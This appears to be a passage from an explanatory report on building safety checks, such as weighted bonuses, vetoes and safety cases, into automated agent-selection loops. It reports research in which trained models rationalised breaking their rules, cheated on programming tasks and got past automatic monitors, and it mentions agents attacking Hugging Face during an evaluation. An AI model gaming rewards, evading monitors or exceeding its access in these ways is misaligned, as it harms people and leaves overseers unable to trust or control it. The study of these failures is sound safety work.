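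One way to make selection account for safety is to add a weighted bonus to the performance score. The bonus is 1 if an action improves a chosen property, such as data confidentiality, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ determines how much performance the bonus is worth. The other way is a veto, which rejects any candidate below a safety threshold, whatever its performance.

Suppose candidate A solves 70% of its tasks and refuses 95% of harmful requests, while candidate B solves 80% and refuses 80%. If the score is the share of tasks solved plus λ times the share of harmful requests refused, B wins whenever λ is below about 0.67. A safety term therefore has the same weakness as a weighted sum of score and cost, because a large enough gain on one measure can offset a loss on the other. A veto on any candidate that refuses less than 90% of harmful requests rejects B, even if B solves every task.

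A safety term also affects only the situations in which the system calculates it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering dangerous requests rewritten as maths problems, which broke the rule against harm. In the original model, which had not been trained on the constitution, the share of seriously harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. In the models trained on the constitution, it reached 60% after 60 steps and about the same level as in the original model after 120.

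In another version, the researchers kept rewarding the model for following its constitution, but on other prompts. The share of harmful answers to the maths problems still reached 65% after 120 steps. In a similar experiment with programming tasks, the extra reward did not reduce cheating at all. Because Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded bad behaviour, this is a harsher test than ordinary selection on performance. But a loop with a flawed benchmark also rewards bad behaviour, and a safety score from other tasks may not correct that.

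Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models trained on the constitution argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because the weapon in question was small. The original model did this before only 34%. After the models were trained on programming tasks, automatic monitors also caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' cheats. Safety training that the performance reward later overcomes may therefore make the remaining misbehaviour harder to find.

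A safety veto avoids trading safety for performance, but it has to compare each candidate with the original system, not just the incumbent. Chen and colleagues scored methods on safety and used general ability as the veto. They rejected a method if the trained model was clearly worse than the original on any of three tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions, allowing for random error. With 1,000 questions and 80% correct answers, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a loss of one point would usually pass. If a loop applied the same rule to safety but compared each candidate with the incumbent, it could lose a point in each of 20 rounds without triggering the veto. Comparing every candidate with the original system, as Chen and colleagues did, would reveal the accumulated loss.

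Vetoes can also miss rare failures. A candidate that does something dangerous in one of every 100 situations has about a 5% chance of passing 300 test scenarios without a failure. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 situations, the chance is 74%. To have a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once, the developers need about 3,000 scenarios per candidate. Testing only the final version makes this more practical, and a test that the loop never uses can't influence which candidates it selects.

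The people who decide on a release can also ask for a safety case in addition to a score. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a coding agent, one step in the argument might be that the agent refuses to write harmful programs, with test results as evidence. A self-modification loop can invalidate such a step without anyone noticing, as AFlow's harmless-looking workflow did. The developers would have to repeat the tests after the last change, or stop the loop from editing the parts the argument depends on.

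An argument that deployment is safe also doesn't cover what agents do before deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when no release decision could have stopped them. A loop repeatedly runs changed agents before anyone has reviewed them, so its developers need a safety argument for running the loop as well as one for releasing the result. The argument for running the loop would have to cover what a bad candidate could reach during its test, including the internet, other agents and the scorer.
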